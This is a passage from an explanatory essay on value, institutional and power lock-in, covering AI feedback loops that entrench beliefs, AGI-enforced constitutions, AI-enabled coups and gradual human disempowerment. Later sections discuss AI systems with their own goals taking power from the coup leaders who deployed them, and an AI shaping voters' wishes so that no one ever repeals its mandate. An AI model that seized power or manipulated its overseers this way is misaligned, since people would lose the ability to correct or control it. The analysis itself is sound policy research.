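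This would remove a source of change that societies have always had. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually progresses because older generations die and newer ones hold better views. Moral progress may depend on the same process. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of each generation abandon their parents' moral outlook. After a hundred generations, only about 0.6 percent of family lines would have kept it throughout. If the rate were deliberately reduced to 0.1 percent, about 90 percent would have kept it.

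The designers can lock in their values without realising it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have had worse moral defects than today's, and that many people at the time would have seen no problem. Grey and Segerie use "value lock-in" more loosely, for values so entrenched that they resist change, but the example also fits the stricter sense. If people in the 1960s had been able to design their successors, they could have made that decade's prejudices permanent while believing they were raising their successors well.

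Value lock-in need not make everyone's values the same. If hundreds of communities each copied their own values faithfully, all those values might survive side by side. Whether that would be global value lock-in depends on how many other values could once have emerged.

Cases like these help explain why MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any individual or regime. MacAskill offers little direct argument for this, but one is easy to construct. The future may change little if a government falls and its successor has the same values, but it may change a lot if a ruler stays in office and comes to hold different values. Regimes still affect whether values persist, since a dictator need never hear an opposing argument and may therefore be less likely to reflect.

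### When beliefs feed on themselves

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, describes a feedback loop that needs no ruler or designer. AI language models learn from what people write, the models' output influences people, and developers then train new models on what those people write. The paper uses a mathematical model to show when this loop would irreversibly entrench a false belief.

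In the model, N agents (one AI system and N − 1 people) try to estimate an unknown quantity, μ. Each agent repeatedly measures μ, with random error. The people share their estimates with the AI system but not with one another, and the AI system combines the estimates and sends everyone the result. The parameter λ₁ is how much the AI system trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI system. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

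People treat the AI system's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice and report the result to the AI system, which feeds it back to them. In each cycle, the confidence that people gain from one another is multiplied by λ₂ when they report to the AI system and by λ₁ when it answers. Because N − 1 people report at once, the total factor is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

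If this factor is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and everyone eventually converges to the truth as new measurements arrive. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest measurements then dominate, and the probability of converging to the truth is zero. With one AI system and 100 people, the factor reaches 1 when both levels of trust are only 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust each source less as a group grows.

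This threshold explains why the simulated groups approached the truth at 0.9 but not at 1.1. At exactly 1, their estimates still moved towards it, but the agents became overconfident. The theorem counts any value other than μ as false, so it does not show that the error would be large. The entrenchment also depends on people's continued trust in the AI system. If a scandal permanently halved that trust, a factor of 1.1 would fall to 0.55, the old echoes would fade and the estimates would return to the truth. Under the uncertainty definition, the false belief is therefore locked in only if such a loss of trust is very unlikely.

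Real people may not update their beliefs as steadily as the model assumes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed data on people who repeatedly received feedback from AI, and found that many reported beliefs did not change, while a smaller number changed more strongly.

### Simulated opinions and real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the people revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, the group converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

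Some of this convergence may come from the language model itself. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), simulated agents lost an average of 44 percent of the variance in their opinions over ten rounds even when they ran alone. Contact with other agents raised the average loss to between 70 and 86 percent, depending on who was connected to whom.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and sorted about 5.4 million concepts from the chats into a tree of clusters. Their main analysis used the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

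To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts and found the smallest cluster that contained both. If the whole tree has T concepts and the shared cluster has C, the score is

1 − log(average of T/C) / log T.

A score of 1 means the concepts are all unrelated, and a score of 0 means they are identical. If every pair shared a cluster of a thousand concepts in a tree of a million, the score would be 0.5.

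Over the year, value-related concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. The evidence was more consistent for the days when the site switched to a new version of a model. The trend turned downwards at all three switches that the researchers could study, although other measures of diversity gave an unclear result for one of them. The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for user identity. All six of their estimates linked new versions to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

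Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The concepts in a conversation are also an imperfect guide to the user's opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention much the same concepts, and someone who starts asking about taxes as well adds diversity of concepts without changing their mind about anything.

It is also unclear whether diversity would keep falling until little was left. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who write with AI help. The diversity of their language falls and then levels off, ending up three times as high when the AI system adapts to each author separately as when it adapts only to the whole population. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, since each person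 might become set in their views while the population remained varied. Including people in groups of AI systems may also help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of only AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI systems kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

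The model is harder to apply to values than to beliefs. It assumes a true answer that everyone can measure, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one. If moral questions have no such answer, a feedback loop might still lead a group to settle on whatever its members favoured early on, but no measurement could show that the group was wrong. Most chatbot users are also not powerful actors, as the definition requires. Their opinions could converge completely while governments and AI companies remained divided. Conversely, if a handful of rulers all relied on the same AI adviser, their values might lock in while the public disagreed as much as ever.

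## Institutional lock-in

A society's institutions can stay fixed while the values of its people, and even its rulers, change. Social scientists define "institution" in two main ways, and an institution can be locked in under one definition but not the other.

### Rules and equilibria

Douglass North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". They include formal rules, such as laws and constitutions, and informal ones, such as customs and codes of conduct. North treated the content of a rule and its enforcement as separate questions. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, compare this with a newer view, in which an institution is what game theorists call an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that persists because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Americans drive on the right because they expect everyone else to do so and do not want to crash. A law telling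 women to drive on the right and men on the left would not create an institution in this sense, because drivers would have little reason to follow it.

Speed limits illustrate the difference between the two definitions. The legal limit on Massachusetts highways is 65 miles per hour, but most drivers ignore it, and the police sometimes stop cars going 85 but never cars going 68. Someone who thinks of institutions as rules might say that drivers and police follow an informal rule that the limit is about 75. Greif and Kingston object that this assumes what needs to be explained. On the other side, Hodgson (2015) argues in *On defining institutions* that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them, and that how people behave is usually a poor basis for a definition.

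A written speed limit is locked in when legislators are very unlikely ever to change the number, but if the institution is the pattern of driving and policing, it is locked in when drivers and police are very unlikely to change what they do. Either can change without the other. Legislators could raise the limit from 65 to 70 without anyone driving differently, or keep it at 65 forever while the police began to fine everyone who reached 66.

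The political scientist Elinor Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules: rules for daily life, rules for making those rules, and constitutional rules above both. Rules at higher levels are harder to change, so a country can lock in its constitution and still rewrite its traffic laws every year.

An equilibrium can be fragile. Suppose a coup needs at least 60 of an army's 100 generals, and anyone who joins a failed coup faces execution. A general who expects few others to join will stay loyal, even if all 100 would prefer a new constitution. Nobody gains by rebelling alone, so obedience to the constitution is an equilibrium. But if a lost war convinces each general that the others are about to rebel, the constitution could fall in a day. The equilibrium is locked in only if such a shift in expectations is very unlikely.

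Institutional lock-in can also decay slowly. Greif and Kingston list three conditions for an institution to perpetuate itself: events must not refute the beliefs behind it, its results must not weaken people's reasons to comply, and newcomers must learn it. Greif and Laitin (2004) argue that an institution's own effects can gradually change the conditions it depends on. For example, a constitution that keeps the peace for a century might fail if the long peace leaves the army with no general who remembers how destructive civil war is.

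### Text, application, function and organisation

When people say that an institution has survived, they may mean any of four things:

- **The written text**, such as the words of a constitution.
- **The rule as applied**, meaning what officials actually require and punish.
- **The function**, meaning what the arrangement does for or to people.
- **The organisation**, meaning a continuing body with its own offices, members and property.

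In Massachusetts, the text and the applied rule differ at any given moment, and they can also diverge over time. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2012) describes four types of change, following earlier work by Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck.

| Type | What happens to the old rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace them | Markets gradually take over from state control in China |
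| Layering | They stay, but people add new rules that alter how they work | A school system based on neighbourhoods adds vouchers |
| Drift | They stay, but outside changes alter their effect | Japan's electoral districts stay put while voters move to the cities |
| Conversion | They stay, but people interpret and apply them in a new way | Officials and judges turn a weak law against job discrimination into a strong one |

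Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party benefited from drift, in which an institution's effects change because its rules are not updated as circumstances change. As cities grew, the party declined to move parliamentary seats to them, which gave rural votes more and more weight.

The financing rule of Social Security, the American public pension programme, changed function over time. In the 1930s, populists pressed President Franklin Roosevelt for much larger benefits. He chose to finance pensions from contributions, which made it hard for politicians to expand the programme recklessly. The populist threat later faded, and conservatives became the main challengers. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on research by Alan Jacobs, explain that the same rule then protected the programme against cuts. One likely reason is that workers who have paid in for decades regard their pensions as earned.

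The financing rule, its application and the organisation that ran it all persisted, but the rule's main political effect changed. It still restrained spending, because larger pensions needed larger contributions, but it now mostly hindered politicians who wanted to cut spending. Someone who correctly predicted in 1940 that contributory financing would last could still have been wrong about whom it would help.

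The law on job discrimination also came to be applied differently. Congress nearly rejected the provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and deliberately passed a weak version. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. According to Mahoney and Thelen, the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Reinterpretation was only part of the cause, because Congress also strengthened the act in 1972. Organisations can change their purpose too. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders gradually turned it into a broader community organisation.

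Mahoney and Thelen expect displacement and conversion where opponents of change have little power to block it. Where opponents can block it, layering is more likely if the rules leave officials little discretion, and drift if they leave a lot. A ban on amendments locks in a constitution's text, but people who want change still have reasons to add new laws around it or let it go out of date, so the society it governs could change completely while the text stays the same.

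### When is it still the same institution?

If a country replaces its constitution one clause at a time until none of the original remains, it may be unclear whether the constitution has survived. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that such questions need not have an answer. For Parfit (1973), the survival of a nation just consists in certain continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest weakened these continuities in England. Once historians know exactly how much, there is no further fact to discover about whether the old nation ended. *Institutional Identity* (Rust, 2019) applies an adapted version of Parfit's account to institutions such as the Crown.

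*The Identity of Animals and People* (Broadview Press, 2011) gives a simpler case. A club stops meeting, and several years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. They can decide to call it the same club, but the decision would be arbitrary because they already know every relevant fact.

A lawyer might judge whether a constitution has remained the same by checking that every change followed its own amendment procedure. This tests legal continuity, but it gives some strange results. A monarchy that lawfully amended itself into a republic would keep the same constitution, while a constitution that rebels abolished and restored word for word a week later would be a new one. Legal continuity matters a great deal for whether old contracts still bind the state, but much less for whether the police can still arrest people for criticising the government.

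The verdict therefore depends partly on what people care about, but how much of the text remains and how officials apply it are matters of fact. The word "same" causes a related confusion. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, points out that a white billiard ball painted red is still the same ball, even though it is no longer exactly as it was. Similarly, people can truthfully say that a country's 200-year-old constitution is still in force even if it now permits what it once prohibited. Anyone who claims institutional lock-in therefore has to specify which continuity they mean.

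### Why institutions last without defenders

Many institutions persist even though nobody is particularly devoted to them. Pierson attributes this to the same increasing returns that Arthur found in technology, including the set-up costs and learning that North described. People also try to back the arrangement they expect to win, which makes it more likely to win.

People often call the resulting commitments "sunk costs", a term Pierson considers unfortunate. To economists, a sunk cost is money that cannot be recovered, so it should not affect later decisions. Past investments in an institution often should affect decisions, because they still bring benefits. Suppose a new legal code would save a country 200 million dollars a year, but retraining its judges and lawyers would cost 5 billion. What they spent learning the old code is gone either way. The country may keep the old code because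 its lawyers' skills are still useful, and because a new code would take 25 years to repay the retraining.

Institutions also depend on one another, forming what North called an "interdependent web". Suppose a country's labour laws and job training system are together worth 10. Replacing both with newer designs would raise the total to 12, but replacing only one would lower it to 6 because the two would no longer fit. A reformer who can change only one at a time would therefore make things worse at first, and the old pair may survive even if everyone would prefer the new one. For this reason, Pierson expects path dependence to be strongest in whole sets of institutions rather than in single ones.

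As evidence that organisations last, Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's study of the 58 American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. That is impressive given how much the country changed, but the study covers only groups that had already become huge, and three-quarters of the 40 older groups had fallen below the threshold by the century's end.

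Governments can sometimes end lock-in by making everyone switch at once. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to the metric system, which would have been hard to coordinate through markets. That switch was fairly cheap, and it is less clear that governments would force an expensive one.

Mahoney and Thelen doubt that institutions sustain themselves as easily as accounts of increasing returns suggest. They argue that the people who benefit from an institution usually have to keep building political support for it. They cite Dan Slater's research on Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades by creating and maintaining a series of coalitions. The balancing this required concentrated power in his hands, but it also weakened the organisations that might later have saved the regime. The two accounts probably fit different institutions. A convention such as driving on the right needs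 no coalition to sustain it, but a tax that transfers money from one group to another gives the losers a constant reason to oppose it.

### Deliberate entrenchment

People can also design an institution to be hard to change. Politicians who expect their rivals to win office one day may want to prevent those rivals from controlling an agency. In a democracy this often means giving up control themselves, and the political scientist Terry Moe observed that they "purposely create structures that even they cannot control". Rulers may also limit their own power because they benefit from doing so. According to Pierson, a monarch who lets parliament control taxation can reassure subjects that their wealth is safe, and the economy may grow faster as a result.

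The sociologist Paul Starr's book *Entrenchment* (2019) defines entrenchment as the making of changes that "become hard to undo" and that make the foundations of society more resistant to stress (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Krammer identifies three mechanisms in a review of the book. Strategic entrenchment is deliberate, as when people write a policy into a constitution. Feedback entrenches a policy by creating supporters for it, as Social Security did among pensioners. Cultural entrenchment comes from beliefs and practices that people's social ties reinforce.

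Policymakers can also use feedback deliberately. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* argues that politicians can achieve the effect of a constitutional rule without enacting one, for example by strengthening their allies or changing who belongs to the political community. Giving the vote to a million loyal supporters may protect a party's policies better than requiring a two-thirds majority to change them.

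Entrenchment differs slightly from lock-in, because an institution can be extremely hard to undo and still be unlikely to last. Starr told DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game* that entrenched things are not eternal, and American slavery is an example. In 1860, investment in slaves exceeded total American investment in railroads and manufacturing, so slaveholders had strong reasons to defend the system. But the United States had also entrenched general principles that contradicted slavery, and the conflict ended in war and abolition. Starr adds that a law may look entrenched only because no determined opponent has attacked it yet, and an autocrat who captures the state may ignore the rules. An institution's survival for centuries is therefore weaker evidence of lock-in if nobody powerful was trying to end it.

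### A constitution enforced by AGI

All these institutions rely on people to apply the rules, and people can lose interest, reinterpret them or rebel. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant country, company or world government could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. **Align a system to the text.** The designers build an AGI system that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
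2. **Give it the means of enforcement.** The system might run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police robots might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and consult the system when the rules are unclear.
3. **Store copies.** The designers keep the system's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it thinks, in many places.
4. **Reload the original.** The systems in charge will change as they learn, so an unchanged copy of the original periodically checks that they still have the same goal.

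The first two steps would remove the weakness in the example of the generals. Human enforcers obey partly because they expect others to obey, but a properly aligned robot would enforce the constitution even if it expected every other robot to rebel.

Storing several copies of data protects it against accidental damage. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point in the data. The chance that most of the copies are wrong at that point is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Extra copies would not help if one event damaged them all, so their owners would need to keep them far apart.

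Reloading the original system guards against drift, which exact copying alone does not prevent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs that a system has drifted. The newer system's aims may plainly contradict the original's stated values. The original, given an accurate summary of the newer system's reasoning, may conclude that the newer system has broken a rule that was never supposed to be broken. Or the newer system's verdicts may depend on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. The paper also suggests having one central source interpret a complex goal and checking that all other systems intend to follow that interpretation. Otherwise, distant parts of the institution might interpret the goal differently and come into conflict. Because a single interpreter could fail, there might need to be several that settle their disagreements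 before anyone acts.

Two countries could use a similar method to enforce a treaty. According to Forethought, each would need to verify that the other's military and police systems were aligned with the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally. Neither country would have to dominate the world, and each could keep its own constitution.

The goal that the designers choose in the first step determines what this would freeze. Imagine a constitution that bans "cruel punishments", and a government that later wants to make a digital prisoner experience one day as a century. The text alone does not settle whether this is cruel. If the goal is to enforce the constitution as the original system understands it, that system's interpretation persists and decides the case. If the designers instead store emulations of the constitution's authors and give them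 the final say, the authors' values decide. They might approve of the punishment because they wanted criminals to suffer more than the text allows. The same text could therefore lead to opposite rulings, either of which would be stable.

Designers could freeze the rule alone only if it needed almost no interpretation, such as a rule that fixes the number of seats for each district. But the effects of such rules can drift as circumstances change. If an AGI system had enforced Japan's old electoral map perfectly, people would still have moved to the cities, and rural votes would still have gained weight. The system would have prevented politicians from correcting the imbalance as well as worsening it. To preserve equal representation, the designers would have to make that the goal and let the system redraw the map.

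## Power lock-in

Someone has power over a question to the extent that they could get their way on it even if they wanted something different. A citizen who always agrees with the king about taxes gets the taxes they want every year, but has no power over them, because taxes would change only if the king changed his mind. By this test, citizens whom a dictatorship has designed to support it have no power, even if they are content.

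Power also differs from the resources that produce it. Suppose three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company that decides by simple majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the smallest shareholder has as much power as the others. If the first buys 2 percent of the company from the second, the shares become 51, 47 and 2, and the first can decide every vote alone.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. An actor may have much of one kind and little of another, so a claim that power has locked in should specify which decisions it covers.

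### Holders, distribution and positions

Lock-in can fix who holds power, how widely power is spread, or the offices through which people exercise it. For example, a council of ten could rule eight billion people and each year replace its longest-serving member with someone chosen by lottery from the whole population. After ten years none of the original members would remain, but power would be just as concentrated. A citizen with sixty years left to live would have about a 1 in 130 million chance of ever serving.

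If the council chose its own new members and always chose them from one party, the party would keep power even though no individual did. Whether the holders of power are locked in can therefore depend on whether "holders" means individuals or a group.

Offices can also outlast their power. A monarchy may survive for centuries while parliament takes over the decisions. Conversely, a country might remain under one-person rule through a series of dictators who each abolish the previous dictator's offices and create new ones.

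| Case | Holders | Distribution | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family rules, first as monarchs and later as party leaders | Fixed | Fixed | Change |
| A lottery fills a ruling council of ten | Change | Fixed | Fixed |
| Dictators overthrow one another and create new offices | Change | Fixed | Change |
| A throne survives while power moves to parliament | Change | Change | Fixed |

The fixed distribution of power matters most to people outside the council, because rotation hardly improves their chance of having a say. Rotation has more effect on what the council decides, since new members may bring different values.

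### What a locked-in ruler leaves open

Power lock-in can leave both values and institutions open to change, because a locked-in ruler can still change religion or rewrite the constitution. It can even make policy harder to predict. Suppose 60 percent of people want to ban meat. The ban is practically certain to pass if 1,001 people chosen at random vote on it, but the chance is only 60 percent if one person chosen at random becomes dictator, at least until people learn who the dictator is.

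No ruler can have both unlimited power and a guarantee of keeping it. Unlimited power includes the power to abdicate, so the ruler would keep it only for as long as they wanted it. If something prevents the ruler from abdicating, such as an AI system that enforces a rule against it, their power is limited in at least that respect. But power lock-in requires only that the ruler is very unlikely to lose power or give it up.

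### The dictator who might change course

MacAskill's case, in the Forethought essay, for calling a world dictator's rise persistently path-dependent has four steps:

1. A world dictatorship does not settle the future by itself, because the dictator might give up power or reflect at length on their values.
2. A dictator may well want to keep power indefinitely, so permanent dictatorship becomes more likely once a dictator is in charge.
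3. Extensive reflection becomes less likely. Moral progress often depends on open debate and on pressure to justify one's views, and a dictator can avoid both.
4. The dictator's rise therefore changes what we should expect of the very distant future, even though many outcomes remain possible.

MacAskill also gives two reasons to expect a change for the worse. First, people who seek and win absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. Second, dictatorship rules out bargains between people with different moral views. For example, if one group cares most about wilderness on Earth and another about building cities in space, both could get most of what they want by bargaining. A dictator who cares about neither has no need to bargain with them.

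To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the chance of permanent dictatorship is 2 percent in a free world and 40 percent once a dictator has taken over. If the future is worth 20 under permanent dictatorship and 100 otherwise, the dictator's rise lowers its expected value from 98.4 to 68. This is a large loss, even though the dictatorship will probably end. But power has not yet locked in under the uncertainty definition, because uncertainty about whether there will be a permanent dictatorship has risen from 0.14 to 0.97 bits. Lock-in would come later, if the dictator decided to stay and found a way to do so.

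The second step depends on ability as well as desire, since many dictators have wanted to rule forever and failed. MacAskill replies that a government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. But a ruler who never dies has more time for a change of heart, and even a small yearly chance of stepping down adds up over thousands of years. Permanent rule therefore requires an extremely stable wish to stay in power.

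The third step is also open to dispute, because a dictator with superintelligent advisers could hear better arguments than any parliament does and would not have to worry about voters disliking the conclusions. But the dictator could also ignore the advisers or order them to stop. MacAskill's argument requires only that dictators be less likely to reflect than a society with open debate, which seems plausible even if some dictators would reflect a great deal.

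Another objection is that stopping one dictator might only make way for another. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all others, because even a small lead could grow into a decisive one. If some dictator were almost certain to emerge from this, a particular dictator's rise would matter only as far as that dictator differed from the alternatives. The argument that a dictator's rise matters is therefore strongest if there was a good chance that nobody would become dictator.

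The claim about dictators' characters may also apply less to someone who inherits control of an AI company than to someone who has spent decades purging rivals. But the argument for path dependence does not depend on this claim, because a dictator who made the future predictably better would also have a persistent effect.

### Locked-in power without a ruler

Power can lock in even if nobody rules over everyone else. International relations theorists call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until new ways of attacking overcame it. MacAskill suggests that such an advantage could last indefinitely if defenders still had it once civilisation had made every major invention, because there would be no new weapons to end it.

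The settlement of space is the main example. If star systems are easy enough to defend, their first owners can keep them indefinitely. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. The first allocation could therefore happen surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technological progress. A "finders keepers" rule would give the stars to the most powerful groups at the time, while an auction would favour the richest. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first.

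How strong must the defenders' advantage be? Suppose an attacker needs k times the defender's resources to win, and a group owns a share s of all resources. The group can hold out against everyone else combined if

ks > 1 − s, which means s > 1/(k + 1).

If k is 10, any group with more than about 9 percent of the total is safe. If k is 1,000, about 0.1 percent is enough. A smaller group is safe only as long as the others do not unite against it. This calculation assumes that a group can use all its resources wherever it is attacked, which would be difficult if its stars were thousands of light years apart.

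In this case, the distribution of power among groups locks in, but each group can still change its own values, laws and leaders. A coup within one group would change who controls its stars without moving any border. Nobody would have power over the whole, which would protect each group from conquest but leave nobody able to correct an unfair initial allocation or stop a group from torturing its own members. MacAskill leaves open whether the result would be good or bad overall.

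### Seizing power and losing it

Advanced AI might lead to power lock-in through a deliberate seizure of power or a gradual loss of influence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people in general could lose influence without anyone planning it.

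Replacing soldiers with AI systems would help coup plotters as well as sitting rulers. A group with sole control of military robots could seize a country without persuading any generals to join it.

A reader's comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the plotters of an AI-enabled coup would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use people to control them. This would make it much easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take power. The leader would hold power only if the systems would carry out orders that conflicted with their goals. Otherwise the leader would be a figurehead, and might not find out until the first serious disagreement.

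In the gradual scenario, people may lose power without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Workers have received around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. If AI systems did almost all the work, most people would lose the wages that pay for their spending. Governments would also depend less on taxing workers and would have less reason to keep them satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and have become less responsive to their citizens.

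Redistribution could keep people rich, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet even basic needs.

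It is less clear who would gain the power that people lost. If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, power might pass to a small group of owners, much as in a coup. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour on such a scale and at such speed. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy, for example, lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong initial position.

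Power might instead pass to the AI systems. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems screen job applicants and decide who gets a loan. But a bank that can replace its loan system still has the final say. The system would have power of its own only if its decisions could prevail against the bank's wishes.

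Nobody might be in control, either. Each AI system might do exactly what its instructions specified, and each company might adopt AI because its competitors had. A company that refused would lose business to the others, so its refusal would change little. Humanity's tiny share of power would then be locked in, while the rest kept moving among companies, states and AI systems. A dictator could choose to give power back, but in this case there might be nobody able to do so.

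People who lose influence might recover it, so the loss alone is not lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to restore it. People who let AI systems make many decisions are not disempowered if they can still challenge those decisions, replace the systems and change the rules.

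Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down, although new technologies have often provoked resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to displace those who hold out and AI-assisted policing to make protest less effective. Much depends on timing, because a general strike could force a government to change course while the economy still needs workers, but not after AI has replaced them.

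### What AI developers promise

AI companies have made public statements about different aspects of power. OpenAI addressed its distribution in principles published in April 2026, promising to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", as quoted in Tokenfeed's *OpenAI publishes principles for a future it is building*. Tokenfeed finds this ironic because OpenAI is one of the few companies closest to building AGI.

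Dario Amodei, the CEO of its rival Anthropic, puts more emphasis on how decisions are made. In a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Power can be legitimate without being widely distributed, since a small group may win a fair election. It can also be widely distributed but illegitimate, as when a large majority illegally takes the vote away from a minority. Neither legitimacy nor wide distribution determines how long power lasts, since an illegal coup may collapse within a week and a lawfully elected government might find a way to stay in power forever.

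According to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Anthropic has also said that it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. This should make it harder for AI systems to take power. But a dictator's control over an army of robots is also human oversight, so this commitment alone does not protect people from other people who control AI.

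One remedy would be for AI systems to refuse orders that would help people seize power, but someone has to decide which orders to refuse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its published rules for model behaviour, warns against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Rules for refusal shift some power from an AI system's users to whoever writes the rules. As a different kind of safeguard, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

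### Delegation that the law can revoke

A dispute in November 2026 raised the question of whether people can hand over decisions to AI without handing over power. Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei had previously said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but in many cases would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, publicly opposed handing over control of society.

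Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that Anthropic's CEO wanted people to give up their free will. Castro recounts that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is clear enough for a self-driving car, because the passenger still chooses where to go. It is less clear for an AI system that allocates a hospital's last intensive care beds, because the system is completing a task but may also be deciding which patients' lives take priority.

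Suppose a parliament puts an AI system in charge of the country's hospitals, power grid and central bank, under a law that a simple majority can repeal at any time. A century later, the law is still in force. If voters review the arrangement every year and keep it because they like the results, they still have power, since they could take back control if they wanted to. The delegation might even be locked in because voters are very unlikely ever to want to end it, but they would not have lost any power.

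The right to repeal would be much less useful if nobody else knew how to run the grid, or if parliament relied on the AI system's own advice about whether to replace it. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will soon no longer understand finance, politics or science. Voters in that position could still repeal the law but might not know when they should. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post on an OpenAI team's blog, opens with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain power.

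In the hardest version, the AI system has shaped what voters want. It would obey a vote to repeal the law, but it can also make sure that no majority ever wants one. This gives it more power than the voters on this question, even though they could legally dismiss it at any time. The voters still seem to pass the test for power, because the law would change if they changed their minds, but the AI system controls whether they do.

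## Formal rules and actual power

The voters in that last case keep the legal right to decide but lose most of their influence over the decision. Political economists distinguish the two as de jure and de facto power. Formal institutions assign de jure power, such as the vote. De facto power comes from wealth, weapons or organisation, regardless of the formal rules. A landowner and a labourer may have one vote each, but the landowner can also evict the labourer, pay for a candidate or hire gunmen.

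Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, used the distinction between de jure and de facto power to explain why changes in formal rules had little effect in much of Latin America. In the nineteenth century Colombia had eight constitutions, Peru nine and Bolivia eleven. Slavery and the colonial systems of forced labour also ended. Yet work on the land changed little in many Latin American countries, and most of them stayed poor and unstable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that people who lose de jure power have a reason to acquire more de facto power, and may acquire enough to cancel the loss.

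### A yearly contest

Their model has a few landowners and a very large number of citizens who work for them. Each period, which could be a year, begins under either democracy or dictatorship, and then three things happen:

1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on the group's de facto power, for example on lobbying, bribes or paramilitaries.
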